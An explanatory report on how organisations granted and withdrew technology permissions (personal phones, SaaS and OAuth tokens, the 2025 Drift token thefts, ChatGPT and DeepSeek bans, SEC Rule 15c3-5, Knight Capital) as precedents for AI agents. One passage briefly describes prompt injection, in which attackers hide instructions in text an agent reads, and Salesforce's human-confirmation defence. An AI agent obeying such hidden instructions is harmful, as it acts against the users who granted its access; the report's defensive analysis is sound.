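The retreat from personal devices was mostly a change in who owned the phone. The analyst Jack Gold told the magazine CIO that employees had at first wanted to replace a company BlackBerry with an iPhone, and by 2015 many employers were offering them the iPhone. Under this arrangement, called *corporate-owned, personally enabled*, the company buys the phone, controls its settings and lets the employee use it privately. Among companies that issued devices, the share providing smartphones rose from 69% in 2013 to 76% in 2014,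 and the share providing tablets rose from 48% to 61%. More firms were banning personal devices, but more were also giving staff mobile access to their systems, so a forecaster who counted only the bans would have wrongly concluded that permissions were shrinking.

Cost was one reason to prefer company phones. Many firms had expected to save money by letting employees buy the hardware, but they still had to pay for management software, app licenses and help desks that could support every model. Intel started its program in 2010, realized early that it wouldn't save much, and justified the program by employees' claims that it saved them 57 minutes a day. In 2014, 44% of companies that provided devices told CompTIA that standardized support was a reason. But Gartner described a manufacturer that cut its costs by 24% after it stopped paying in full for half of its company phones and gave those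 users $30 a month instead.

California's courts then made mandatory BYOD more expensive for employers. Colin Cochran, a customer service manager at Schwan's Home Service, sued on behalf of some 1,500 managers to recover the cost of using their personal phones for work, according to the National Law Review. In August 2014 a state appeals court held that an employer who requires employees to make work calls on their own phones must pay a reasonable percentage of the bill, even if they have unlimited minutes (Justia's *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service*). It sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider whether the managers could sue as a group. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision that November (Kimberlin, 2014).

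The ruling still let employers allow personal phones but added another condition, a payment. It also can't have started the retreat, because CompTIA collected its 2014 data in March, five months before the decision, and by then the share of firms with a ban had already risen by 11 of the eventual 19 points.

AppleInsider's *Apple's alliance with IBM counters BYOD 'nightmare' for companies adopting iPhone* (2014) reported that as many as six in ten employees at one Wall Street firm had chosen to go back to carrying a company BlackBerry alongside their own iPhone. Some of the software for managing employees' phones drained the battery or interfered with popular apps.

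No single breach seems to have caused the retreat, though security was a concern throughout. CompTIA found that the largest organizations were the most likely to prohibit personal devices, for reasons of security and compliance, and Gold thought the benefits often didn't outweigh the risks. One in five companies in Kaspersky's survey admitted losing data after an employee's device went missing. In a survey described by Howarth (2014), 67% of respondents worried about data loss and 16% said that personal devices had caused loss or theft. But one stolen phone usually exposes one employee's email and files, far less than Capital One lost in 2019, and firms could respond to steady, small losses with passcodes and remote wiping. There may also have been larger breaches that nobody traced to a personal phone.

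### Gartner's prediction for 2017

In 2013 Gartner predicted that half of employers would *require* employees to supply their own devices by 2017. In its late 2012 survey of 2,053 chief information officers, 38% of companies expected to stop providing devices by 2016.

Firms didn't come close to requiring personal devices as widely as Gartner predicted. In CompTIA's 2015 survey, only 7% of firms left devices entirely to their employees. Avasant's 59% for 2017 counts firms that allowed personal devices, and about 85% of those firms would have had to require them for Gartner to have been right. Neither survey measured exactly what Gartner predicted, and CompTIA's figures cover only the United States, but it's hard to see how the prediction could have come true.

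Gartner was right that personal devices would remain common at work, but it wrongly assumed that the trend toward allowing them would continue until firms required them. The forecast relied on what technology chiefs intended to do, much as the Israeli curriculum team had relied on its own plans, and Gartner's 2026 predictions about agents are worth checking for the same reliance on intentions. The 2013 report gave a reason to doubt the forecast, since only 22% of the leaders surveyed believed they had made a strong business case for BYOD. Gartner also expected that by 2016 most employees who used their own devices for work would get no direct subsidy, but in California the Cochran ruling made that unlawful for employees required to make work calls on their own phones.

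## Online software: staff connected it first, and approval came later

Employees usually had to ask the IT department to connect a personal phone to work email, but they could start using online software without asking. A sales team could find a customer database on the web, pay with a manager's credit card and start using it the same afternoon. Security staff might not learn about it until months later, when the team already depended on it.

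With *software as a service* (SaaS), the seller runs the program on servers it owns or rents, and customers pay a subscription to use it through a browser. Before SaaS, a department that wanted a new program needed IT to provide a server, install the software and back up the data, so IT could block a purchase by not helping. Departments could subscribe to SaaS without that help, so IT could object only once it noticed the purchase.

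### The software IT didn't know about

In 2015 Cisco, which makes network equipment, compared the number of cloud services that IT departments at large companies thought their companies used with the number found on their networks. The departments estimated 51 on average. The real average was 730, up from 575 in the second half of 2014, according to Channel Insider's *Businesses Underestimate Shadow IT, Cisco Warns*. Cisco called this a 15-fold gap, up from sevenfold a year earlier, and predicted that it would reach 20-fold by the end of 2015, with more than 1,000 services per company.

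The number of services did pass 1,000. Constellation Research's *Cisco Targets Shadow IT with Cloud Consumption As a Service* (2016) reported a new average of 1,220, "up to 25 times" what IT departments believed. That multiple was the extreme. IT departments' average estimate had also risen, to 91 by Cisco's account, so the average company used about 13 times as many services as IT thought. The earlier averages imply a slightly higher multiple, 14. The growth from 730 to 1,220 is also uncertain. Cisco described both figures as coming from data that ended in July 2015, so it may have changed which customers or services it counted.

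Cisco had a commercial interest in its figures. Its 2015 post ended by recommending a Cisco assessment of cloud use, and it published the 2016 figures alongside a paid service for tracking unapproved software. The number of services is also a poor measure of risk, because a website that one employee opened once can count as much as a program that holds the whole customer list. Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester, told reporters that his own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30% or 40%, according to CIO Dive. If Cser meant the share of services that IT doesn't know about, his estimate is far below the 93% in Cisco's figures, but it would still mean that IT was missing about one service in three.

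CityMD, which runs urgent-care clinics around New York, was an early user of Cisco's tracking service. It found more than 500 services in use, though its IT department officially supported only 15 or 20. Cisco also cited research in which 83% of IT staff admitted to using unapproved software or services themselves.

Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* more recently put the average enterprise at more than 100 apps. That figure covers software that companies deploy, including whatever IT approved, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2016. Auth0 belongs to Okta, which sells login and access controls for those apps.

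Cisco advised companies not to ban public cloud services, since employees had made clear they wanted the choice. It recommended finding out which services employees used and deciding which to keep. Constellation Research noted that a company could monitor use either to eliminate unapproved services or to learn what employees needed and support it. When IT chose to keep a service, it could check for outside certification, as it had with cloud providers, but this time the check came after employees had put company data into the service.

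### One click, and a credential that lasts

Until someone connects an unapproved program to another system, it holds only what employees type or upload. Most online software makes such connections with OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens. Suppose a sales employee wants a website chatbot to save visitors' details in Salesforce, a widely used customer database:

1. The employee clicks "connect" in the chatbot's settings, which opens Salesforce's own login page.
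2. The employee logs in there, so the chatbot's maker never sees the password. Salesforce then lists what the chatbot is requesting, such as permission to read and change customer records.
3. The employee clicks "allow", and Salesforce issues two credentials to the chatbot. The access token opens the data but expires fairly soon. The *refresh token* lets the chatbot obtain a new access token whenever the old one runs out.
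4. The chatbot goes on reading and changing records, long after the employee has forgotten about it, until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

The employee proves who they are only once, in step 2. A thief who later steals the refresh token may not need the password or the code sent to the employee's phone. Administrators can make refresh tokens expire, but then the connection breaks and somebody has to click "allow" again. Replit, which makes an AI coding agent, tells users they can avoid this in Salesforce by setting refresh tokens to "valid until revoked".

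The employer may not know the connection exists. According to the security company Field Effect, an employee of the web hosting company Vercel used a work account to sign up for a consumer product from the AI company Context.ai and approved "Allow All" permissions. Hackers probably stole tokens from Context.ai and appear to have used one to enter the employee's Google Workspace account, which holds work email and documents. Vercel wasn't a business customer of Context.ai, so Vercel's security staff may never have had a reason to examine Context.ai.

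An AI agent that updates Salesforce or answers email commonly gets access through the same "allow" button as other online software, so the access token that button issues is the closest technical precedent for an agent's permissions. The list of permissions the user accepts determines what the agent can access. The token also gives the agent autonomy by default, because the user consents once to a whole category of actions rather than approving each one beforehand.

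That was easier to accept when the connected program did the same few things every day. An agent chooses its own next step, so its developers don't know in advance what access it will need. Shashwat Sehgal, who runs the access-control company P0 Security, argues in TechNadu's *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security* that developers therefore give agents broad permissions. He saw the same habit in the early cloud, where most teams needed months or years to clean up excess permissions.

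An agent may also hold several tokens at once. Auth0 gives the example of a company that keeps sales data in Salesforce and payroll in Workday, both online programs. A thief with a sales credential can't open the payroll, but an agent with access to both removes that barrier. Auth0 argues that confining an agent to one system makes it safe but useless, and recommends credentials that cover a single task and expire when it ends. Auth0 sells a service that provides such credentials, but its recommendation also follows from applying least privilege to each task.

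Approving individual actions requires a separate control. In August 2025, Salesforce made its own customer-service agents ask a person to confirm before canceling an order, resetting a password or updating a customer's contact details, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*. It wanted to reduce the risk of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Salesforce described the change as proactive and did not cite an attack.

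### Facebook and Google change the rules in 2018

The best-known abuse of the "allow" button involved consumers. About 270,000 people let a personality quiz read their Facebook profiles, and Facebook's rules at the time also let the quiz collect data about their friends. The quiz's maker gave Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, data about as many as 87 million people. By the time newspapers exposed the full story in March 2018, Facebook had ended apps' general access to friends' data.

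In April 2018 Facebook went further by stopping apps from requesting details such as users' religious and political views, requiring its own approval for apps that used data from groups, and cutting off apps that a user hadn't opened for three months. That October, Google announced that only apps that improved email itself, such as mail programs and backup tools, could keep reading Gmail messages. Their makers also had to pay for an outside security assessment, which Google expected to cost from $15,000 to $75,000 or more.

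The bans on collecting friends' data and sensitive profile details withdrew access that apps had previously been allowed, as did Google's exclusion of apps that had no email function. Both companies added conditions for the remaining apps but kept the "allow" button. Neither needed the consent of the users who had clicked it. A platform can change the rules for all its users at once, while a company that bans personal phones changes them only for its own staff.

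### JPMorgan Chase's letter

On April 26, 2025, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, argued in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that online software was weakening the global economic system (Opet, 2025). Companies used to keep their internal data separate from the systems that outsiders could reach. Access tokens now connect suppliers directly to that data, often with few further checks. Opet's example was an AI tool that organizes calendars through "read only" access to corporate email. The tool can't change anything, but anyone who breaks into it can read confidential messages.

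Several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents over the previous three years, and the bank had isolated some of those suppliers. Opet expected AI agents to amplify the risk. He wanted suppliers to show continuously that their controls worked, not just pass annual checks. He also urged customers to reject these connections until better ones existed.

Companies rarely publish the connections they turn down, so it is hard to tell whether customers rejected any. In its letter, JPMorgan did not announce that it would stop buying online software, and it acknowledged that suppliers often sold their products only as SaaS, which leaves customers little room to refuse. One supplier's experience four months later is better evidence of how companies behave.

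### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift was a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, held the tokens that gave Drift access to customers' Salesforce accounts and other systems. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes how a hacker stole the tokens, based on an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, the hacker had access to the account where Salesloft stored its code. The hacker then entered Drift's servers and took the tokens.

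From August 8 to at least August 18, the hacker used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the hacker then searched the data for passwords and keys that might give access to more systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they included Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Cloudflare. All four sell security products, but they couldn't protect tokens that a supplier held.

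The hacker used access that customers had granted to Drift's chatbot. The chatbot's AI played no known part in the theft, and a program with no AI could have held the same access tokens.

The first response was mild. On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesloft asked administrators to log in and reconnect it. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Some customers were more cautious. Workday, which learned of the problem on August 23, disconnected Drift and began removing related connections.

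On August 28 Salesforce disabled Drift's connection for all customers. Later that day it disabled every other Salesloft connection, although Salesloft said nobody had found malicious activity in its main product. Google cut Drift's link to Google Workspace the same day, after discovering that the hacker had also read email in a very small number of accounts. The dates below come from Salesloft's updates and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025).

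| What stopped | Cut off | Restored | Type of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's main product connecting to Salesforce | August 28, 2025 | September 7, 2025 | Pause of 10 days |
| The Drift chatbot itself | September 5, 2025 | September 16, 2025 | Pause of 11 days |
| Drift connecting to Salesforce | August 28, 2025 | No return announced | Withdrawal |

During the ten days without the Salesforce connection, Salesloft's customers could still call and email prospects, but new activity didn't reach their Salesforce records, and their sales forecasts were stale or unavailable. Salesforce restored the connection after Mandiant verified that Salesloft's main systems were separate from Drift's. The Drift chatbot returned with new credentials, better logs and narrower internal privileges.

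Salesforce never restored Drift's connection, as far as its notices show. On September 7 it said Drift would stay disabled "until further notice", and it closed the case on June 17, 2026, without announcing any change. Salesloft reported in September that many of Drift's other connections were working again, but it didn't list them, so it's unclear whether the Google connection was among them.

### What changed afterwards

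In November 2025 Salesforce also revoked the tokens of Gainsight, which sells software for managing relationships with existing customers, and removed its apps from the marketplace. BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances* traces the data theft that prompted this to the Drift breach. If that's right, the first round of revocations did not remove all of the danger. Salesforce reconnected Gainsight after Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike checked its repairs.

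For a while, Gainsight's customers also had to reauthorize the connection about every 30 days. On January 26, 2026, after "extensive technical and executive-level discussions" with Salesforce, Gainsight announced that they no longer had to. The two companies had concluded the requirement was unnecessary because Gainsight's software already replaced its refresh tokens automatically.

Automatic replacement shortens the time a stolen token is useful, but it doesn't make anyone reconsider whether Gainsight still needs the access. A monthly request gave customers a chance to do that, though approval fatigue might have turned it into a formality. Gainsight's access was paused and then resumed with an added condition, which lasted about two months at most.

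Salesforce has also changed the rules for new connections. It deprecated its older type of app connection in spring 2026, according to Vonage's *How to create a Salesforce external client app*, and developers now have to set up a newer type. Existing connections of the older type keep working without changes, according to Apideck's *Salesforce — CRM API*. Neither Vonage nor Apideck attributes the change to the thefts.

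Customers who wanted to leave Salesloft had few safer alternatives. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* still ranked it among the leading providers and noted that its competitors relied just as heavily on connections to other software. A company could drop Drift fairly easily, but giving up such connections altogether would have required changing how its sales department worked.

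On March 6, 2026, Salesloft and its merger partner Clari named 1mind as Drift's successor, according to 1mind (2026). Salesloft announced that Drift would close gradually and presented this as a move to better AI, without mentioning the thefts. The thefts may have contributed, since a sales chatbot is much less useful if it can't connect to Salesforce. 1mind sells AI agents that question potential buyers on websites, join video calls and send the information they collect to Salesloft's sales software. It describes them as working like "autonomous employees", so customers who switch to 1mind will be replacing a chatbot with software meant to do more on its own.

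## Workplace chatbots: the bans of 2023 and how they ended

Employees could start using a chatbot even more easily than other online software. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser could paste in a contract or a page of code and ask for a summary or a correction, without connecting the chatbot to a company system. Within six months, several large companies had restricted it and Italy had blocked it nationwide. The best-known bans have mostly ended, though companies tended to approve a different version of the product from the one they had banned.

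### Who banned ChatGPT, and why

JPMorgan Chase restricted employees' use of ChatGPT across the firm in February 2023. No incident prompted the restriction, which was part of the bank's normal controls on third-party software, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023). Retail Banker International listed Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo among the banks that also barred it. Banks had a financial reason for caution, because US regulators had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on a dozen of them in 2021 and 2022 over employees' unauthorized use of private messaging services.

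*Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reported that Samsung's Device Solutions division had found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT, in one case to check source code for errors. After the leak, on May 1, 2023, Samsung announced a ban to a different division, Device eXperience, which makes phones and home appliances. According to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, employees there could no longer use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. They could still use the chatbots outside work, but could not enter company information.

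Samsung's memo said that data stored on another firm's servers would be hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users (The Japan Times, 2023). In an internal survey the month before, 65% of respondents also saw a security risk. Employees who broke the rule could lose their jobs, but Samsung called the ban temporary from the start (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*; KED Global).

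These fears had some basis. OpenAI said at the time that it trained its models on what users submitted, and it warned users not to upload anything confidential (Fortune, 2023). A bug in ChatGPT had also leaked user data in March 2023. Apple also restricted ChatGPT that May, fearing that employees would upload confidential information, and asked them to avoid GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft-owned coding tool. IT Pro's *Apple staff restricted from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot* called this a blanket ban, but Fortune, citing the same Wall Street Journal report, said it covered only some workers.

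Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed the broadest ban. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy at home as well as at work. The Garante mentioned the March leak, but most of its objections concerned how OpenAI ran the service. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces them: OpenAI didn't tell people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, processed inaccurate information about them and didn't check users' ages.

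### How common bans were, and what staff typed in anyway

Most organizations never banned chatbots. Cisco surveys privacy and security professionals every year, and its *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024) found that 27% of 2,600 respondents worked for organizations that had banned generative AI "for the time being". Far more organizations set partial limits, with 63% restricting what data employees could enter and 61% restricting which tools they could use.

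In the same survey, 48% said that non-public company information had been entered into these tools, and 45% said that employee information had. A year later the figures were 42% and 46%, according to HRD's *Nearly half of organisations entering employee info into GenAI*. Some of this use was probably legitimate, since an organization may allow confidential data in a tool it has approved. But the respondents were the people responsible for protecting the data, so the figures for ordinary staff could well be higher.

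Bans then became rare. Cisco (2026) appears to show the share of organizations with bans falling from 28% in its 2025 edition to 7% in a September 2025 survey of more than 5,200 people. The chart's label mentions both outright bans and limits on data entry, but the figures most likely describe bans, since 28% is close to the previous year's 27% for bans and far below the 63% that had limited data entry. Cisco also nearly doubled its sample between the two editions, which could explain a small change but probably not a 21-point drop.

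Cisco's explanation is that blanket bans were hard to enforce and didn't fit how people worked. It offers no direct evidence for this, but the same thing happened with personal phones.

### What replaced the bans

| Who imposed the ban | Start | Approved use began | Time between | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | March 30, 2023 | April 28, 2023 | 4 weeks | The same ChatGPT, with new notices, an opt-out from training and an age check |
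| JPMorgan Chase | February 2023 | Summer 2024 | About 17 months | OpenAI's model inside the bank's own portal |
| Apple | May 2023 | November 2025 | 30 months | An in-house app running models Apple approved |
| Samsung (Device eXperience) | May 2023 | June 2026 | 37 months | ChatGPT Enterprise and other outside tools |

Italy was quickest because the Garante told OpenAI exactly what to do. Two weeks into the ban it published a list of demands, which Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* sets out in full. By April 30 OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, let people object to training on their data, and ask users their age. It had until the end of September to introduce real age verification. OpenAI met enough of these demands to return on April 28, and it made many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a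 ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, largely on procedural grounds, PPC Land reported.

JPMorgan built a portal called LLM Suite that gives employees access to outside models. It launched with OpenAI's, so staff got much the same technology that the bank had restricted. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, said in NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant* that the bank set up the portal to keep its data from being used to train the model. About 50,000 employees had access by late July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). JPMorganChase (2025) reported 200,000 users within eight months of the release and partly attributed the growth to employee demand.

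Apple kept more of the system under its own control. Its app, Enchanté, runs on employees' machines or private servers and offers Apple's models alongside Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026). It can also read files on an employee's Mac, which is more access than a public chatbot had in 2023. Neither MacRumors nor 9to5Mac mentions Apple lifting its restriction on outside tools, so it may still be in force.

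Samsung employees mostly had to use the company's own AI, Gauss, although affiliates such as the battery maker Samsung SDI allowed ChatGPT earlier, as SamMobile reported. Device eXperience began allowing ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on June 12, 2026, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced ChatGPT Enterprise for all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and all Device eXperience staff worldwide. The 37 months in the table are therefore the time employees went without approved outside chatbots, though they had Gauss for part of it.

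Three terms could answer the objections of 2023, though the public record is much better for some than for others:

- **No training on the customer's data.** This was JPMorgan's stated condition, and Italy obtained a weaker version in the form of an opt-out.
- **Central accounts.** The company decides who can use the tool and can close an account when someone leaves. OpenAI lists user and access management among the features that Samsung gets, along with data protection and security controls.
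- **Logging.** A company that runs its own portal can record what employees type. After the messaging penalties a bank would have good reason to, but JPMorgan's public statements don't cover it.

Under all of these terms, data still leaves the company. Samsung objected in 2023 to storing information on outside servers, but three years later it signed up for an outside service with better controls. Cloud customers had likewise accepted audits and contracts instead of running their own servers.

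Cisco (2026) found that only 55% of organizations required contract terms on data ownership and usage rights from AI suppliers, although 79% said their suppliers were willing to adjust terms or settings to limit data exposure. If 7% had bans and 55% required such terms, at least 38% did neither. Those organizations may have replaced a ban with trust in the supplier, or they may never have had a ban.

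### DeepSeek

Government bans on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, have instead spread. Texas became the first US state to bar it from state devices on January 31, 2025, according to Government Technology. Silicon UK's *Australia Bans China’s DeepSeek On Government Devices* reported that Australia banned it from all federal government systems and devices within days. South Korea then blocked it on official devices (Lim, 2025, *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*). In July 2025, the Czech Republic barred its public administration from using any DeepSeek service.

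The US federal government joined them late. The Department of Homeland Security issued an order in late July 2026 and made it public on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order bans DeepSeek from most civilian agencies but doesn't cover private computers or personal use. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), noted that the department didn't specify the threats.

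Governments were still adding bans in the autumn of 2026, when private companies had largely dropped theirs. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the age of the government bans, which proves little. Australia's was only 20 months old when the US order became public, while Samsung's lasted 37 months. Whether a ban followed an incident does not explain why governments and companies differed. OECD's *Global Ban on AI Chatbot DeepSeek Over Security and Privacy Fears* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the early DeepSeek bans as preventive and recorded no actual harm, but JPMorgan's ban, which ended, was also preventive.

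One likely reason is that governments object to the supplier's country. DeepSeek stores data in China, according to its privacy policy, and no contract can put the company beyond the Chinese government's reach. Agencies could avoid the storage problem by running DeepSeek's open-source models on their own servers, but the US order also requires them to remove the models and technology developed with them. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, pointed out that agencies will struggle to find every outside product built on DeepSeek, so some may stay in use despite the ban.

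The other reason is that these bans cause little disruption, because a civil servant who can't use DeepSeek can use another chatbot. A JPMorgan analyst in 2023 had no approved alternative. In 2025, governments mostly had both a distrusted supplier and plenty of substitutes, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered more. If Apple's restriction still applies, it suggests that a substitute may be enough on its own, because Apple has no comparable quarrel with OpenAI's home country. Either way, a ban on one product is weak evidence of how an organization will treat the whole category. The same is true of AI agents, where some companies restricted OpenClaw by name.

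Italy offers a partial comparison, because its regulator acted against both OpenAI and DeepSeek on privacy grounds. ChatGPT was back in four weeks, but BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* still listed the Italian action against DeepSeek at least five months after it began.

### Compared with phones and the cloud

Organizations accepted chatbots faster than personal phones, as far as the surveys can show. In 2012, five years after the iPhone's release, 11% of IT departments surveyed by Bradley and colleagues prohibited personal devices. Cisco's figure of 7% prohibiting generative AI came less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Cloud computing took much longer to gain acceptance. As late as 2014, fewer than one in five EU firms paid for it. Companies had to transfer existing systems to the cloud, but they could add a chatbot without replacing anything.

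The history of phones also suggests that the 7% figure may not be final. CompTIA found that bans on personal devices rose again after 2013, while employers issued more phones themselves. JPMorgan's portal and Samsung's ChatGPT Enterprise accounts resemble those company phones, and an employer that provides its own chatbot access can more easily forbid personal accounts.

Chatbots were also easier to approve than agents. In 2023 they mostly produced text, and a person decided what to do with it, which puts them at the bottom two levels of Gartner's scale. Companies that approved them quickly therefore had to decide who could see the data, but not what the software could do without human approval. In 2024, Heitsenrether described agents as a later stage of JPMorgan's plan, after giving employees the models and connecting the bank's own data. Samsung's employees got chatbots and an agent at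 the same time, since the 2026 agreement included Codex, an OpenAI agent that can write software and build automated workflows.

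## Three permissions that were withdrawn: unfiltered market access, USB drives and Office macros

Cloud computing, personal phones, online software and chatbots all outlasted the objections to them, but the next three permissions were withdrawn. The US stock market regulator stopped brokers from letting clients' programs trade without checks, the Defense Department banned USB drives, and Microsoft blocked macros in Office files that come from the internet. Because this section covers only reversals, it can't show how often they happen. The cases are more useful for showing how much harm people tolerated first and who had to step in.

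### How clients' programs reached the exchange unchecked

Only registered brokers may join a US stock exchange, so everyone else needs a broker to trade there. The broker puts its own identifier on each order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) called this identifier a "special pass". By the late 2000s, some brokers were lending their identifiers to clients.

The cautious version of this arrangement sent a client's order through the broker's computers, which could stop it. In the riskiest version, called *unfiltered* or *naked* access, the order went straight to the exchange without being checked by the broker. The broker was still legally responsible for every order under its identifier, but might not know what its client was trading. Some brokers relied on clients' assurances that they had suitable checks of their own.

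Clients wanted naked access because checks take time. Many were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within thousandths of a second. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, explained in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* (2010) that they mainly wanted an advantage of a fraction of a second. One estimate put naked access at 38% of daily US share trading, while the broker Lime Brokerage gave a range of 10% to 38%. In the terms used for AI agents, these programs had wide access, needed no approvals and could run all day.

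Some programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. Suppose one malfunctions and keeps ordering 300 shares at $20 each, and nobody notices for two minutes:

1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

The example comes from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which also lists errors that had already happened. On September 30, 2008, a large number of mistaken orders from one market participant drove Google's share price down by as much as 93%, and many trades had to be canceled. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

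Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risk. But they could lose their fastest-trading clients to brokers that did, and the SEC feared that this competition would eventually push them to offer it too. A market-wide rule removed that pressure.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 on November 3, 2010. The rule ended naked access by making every broker run automatic checks before an order goes out. The checks must reject an order if:

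- it would take a client past its credit limit, or the broker past its own capital limit;
- its price or size looks wrong, or it seems to duplicate other orders;
- the client or broker may not trade that security; or
- it breaks another regulation that applies before an order reaches the market.

The credit and capital limits cover total exposure, so a thousand small mistakes count together. Limits on the refund agent would have to add up its $20 refunds in the same way. The broker must control the checks itself, with a narrow exception for clients that are also brokers. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

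Clients had a workable substitute for unfiltered access, because they could keep using a broker's identifier as long as their orders went through the broker's checks. Most brokers already had such checks or similar ones. The SEC estimated that a broker that had to build or substantially upgrade a system would initially spend about $51,000, though one firm that wrote to the SEC thought buying suitable systems would cost over $2 million a year.

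Small trading firms stood to lose the most. One commenter warned that the delay would make some firms' trading programs useless and put them out of business. The SEC accepted that the rule might drive out some smaller competitors and reduce trading, but thought the protection justified this. Nearly all of the 47 letters it received supported the rule's general aim, so the firms that stood to lose were a minority even within the industry.

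Automated trading continued. Traders could no longer skip the checks, but they could still let a program decide what to buy and sell without a person approving each order. When the SEC adopted the rule, high-frequency trading accounted for an estimated 50% or more of US share volume (SEC, 2010). Three years later, the agency described automated trading as increasingly important to the market. The rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC invited comments on the rule's paperwork in a *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* (2025).

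### How much the flash crash had to do with it

The rule came six months after a famous market panic, which may look like its cause. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, already down nearly 4%, fell a further 5.5% in five minutes, to about 9% below the previous day's close. It then regained most of that in about 90 seconds. One stock that had opened above $40 briefly traded for a penny, and the exchanges canceled trades in 326 securities. These details come from *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro's (2010) testimony to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later.

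On January 13, almost four months before this "flash crash", the SEC had voted to propose the rule and had approved a narrower one that Nasdaq had filed in 2008.

The crash also had a different origin. *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (Rooney, 2010) reports that federal regulators concluded a large investor had set it off by using an automated program to sell futures, which were contracts to bet on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold 75,000 of them, worth over $4 billion, into a market already nervous about Europe's economy. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the agency that regulates futures, concluded that there was "no one culprit". Rule 15c3-5 covers securities such as shares, options and bonds, so its checks probably wouldn't have applied to the futures sale. Schapiro's testimony listed six working hypotheses about the cause, and naked access wasn't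 among them.

The crash may still have helped the rule through. Schapiro told the senators that it added "greater urgency" to the SEC's existing proposals. When the SEC voted, Schapiro (2010) cited the crash once in *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting*, as proof that trouble in one market can spread quickly to others. In May she had expected the SEC to act by the summer, but it took until November, so the extra urgency didn't noticeably speed up the rule.

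The crash did lead directly to a *circuit breaker*. Within two weeks, the exchanges proposed pausing trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes.

Naked access therefore lasted for years despite known risks and smaller errors. Brokers had to start complying with the SEC's rule on July 14, 2011, almost three years after the Google error, and the SEC gave them until November 30 to meet some of the requirements.

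### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, for itself and its customers. It had been subject to the new rule for about a year when a mistake in its software nearly destroyed it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg in its router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. It left the code on its servers.
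2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares of an order it had already traded. Power Peg had relied on that count to know when to stop. Nobody retested it.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On August 1 customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which started Power Peg. Without a working count, the server kept sending new orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

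In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

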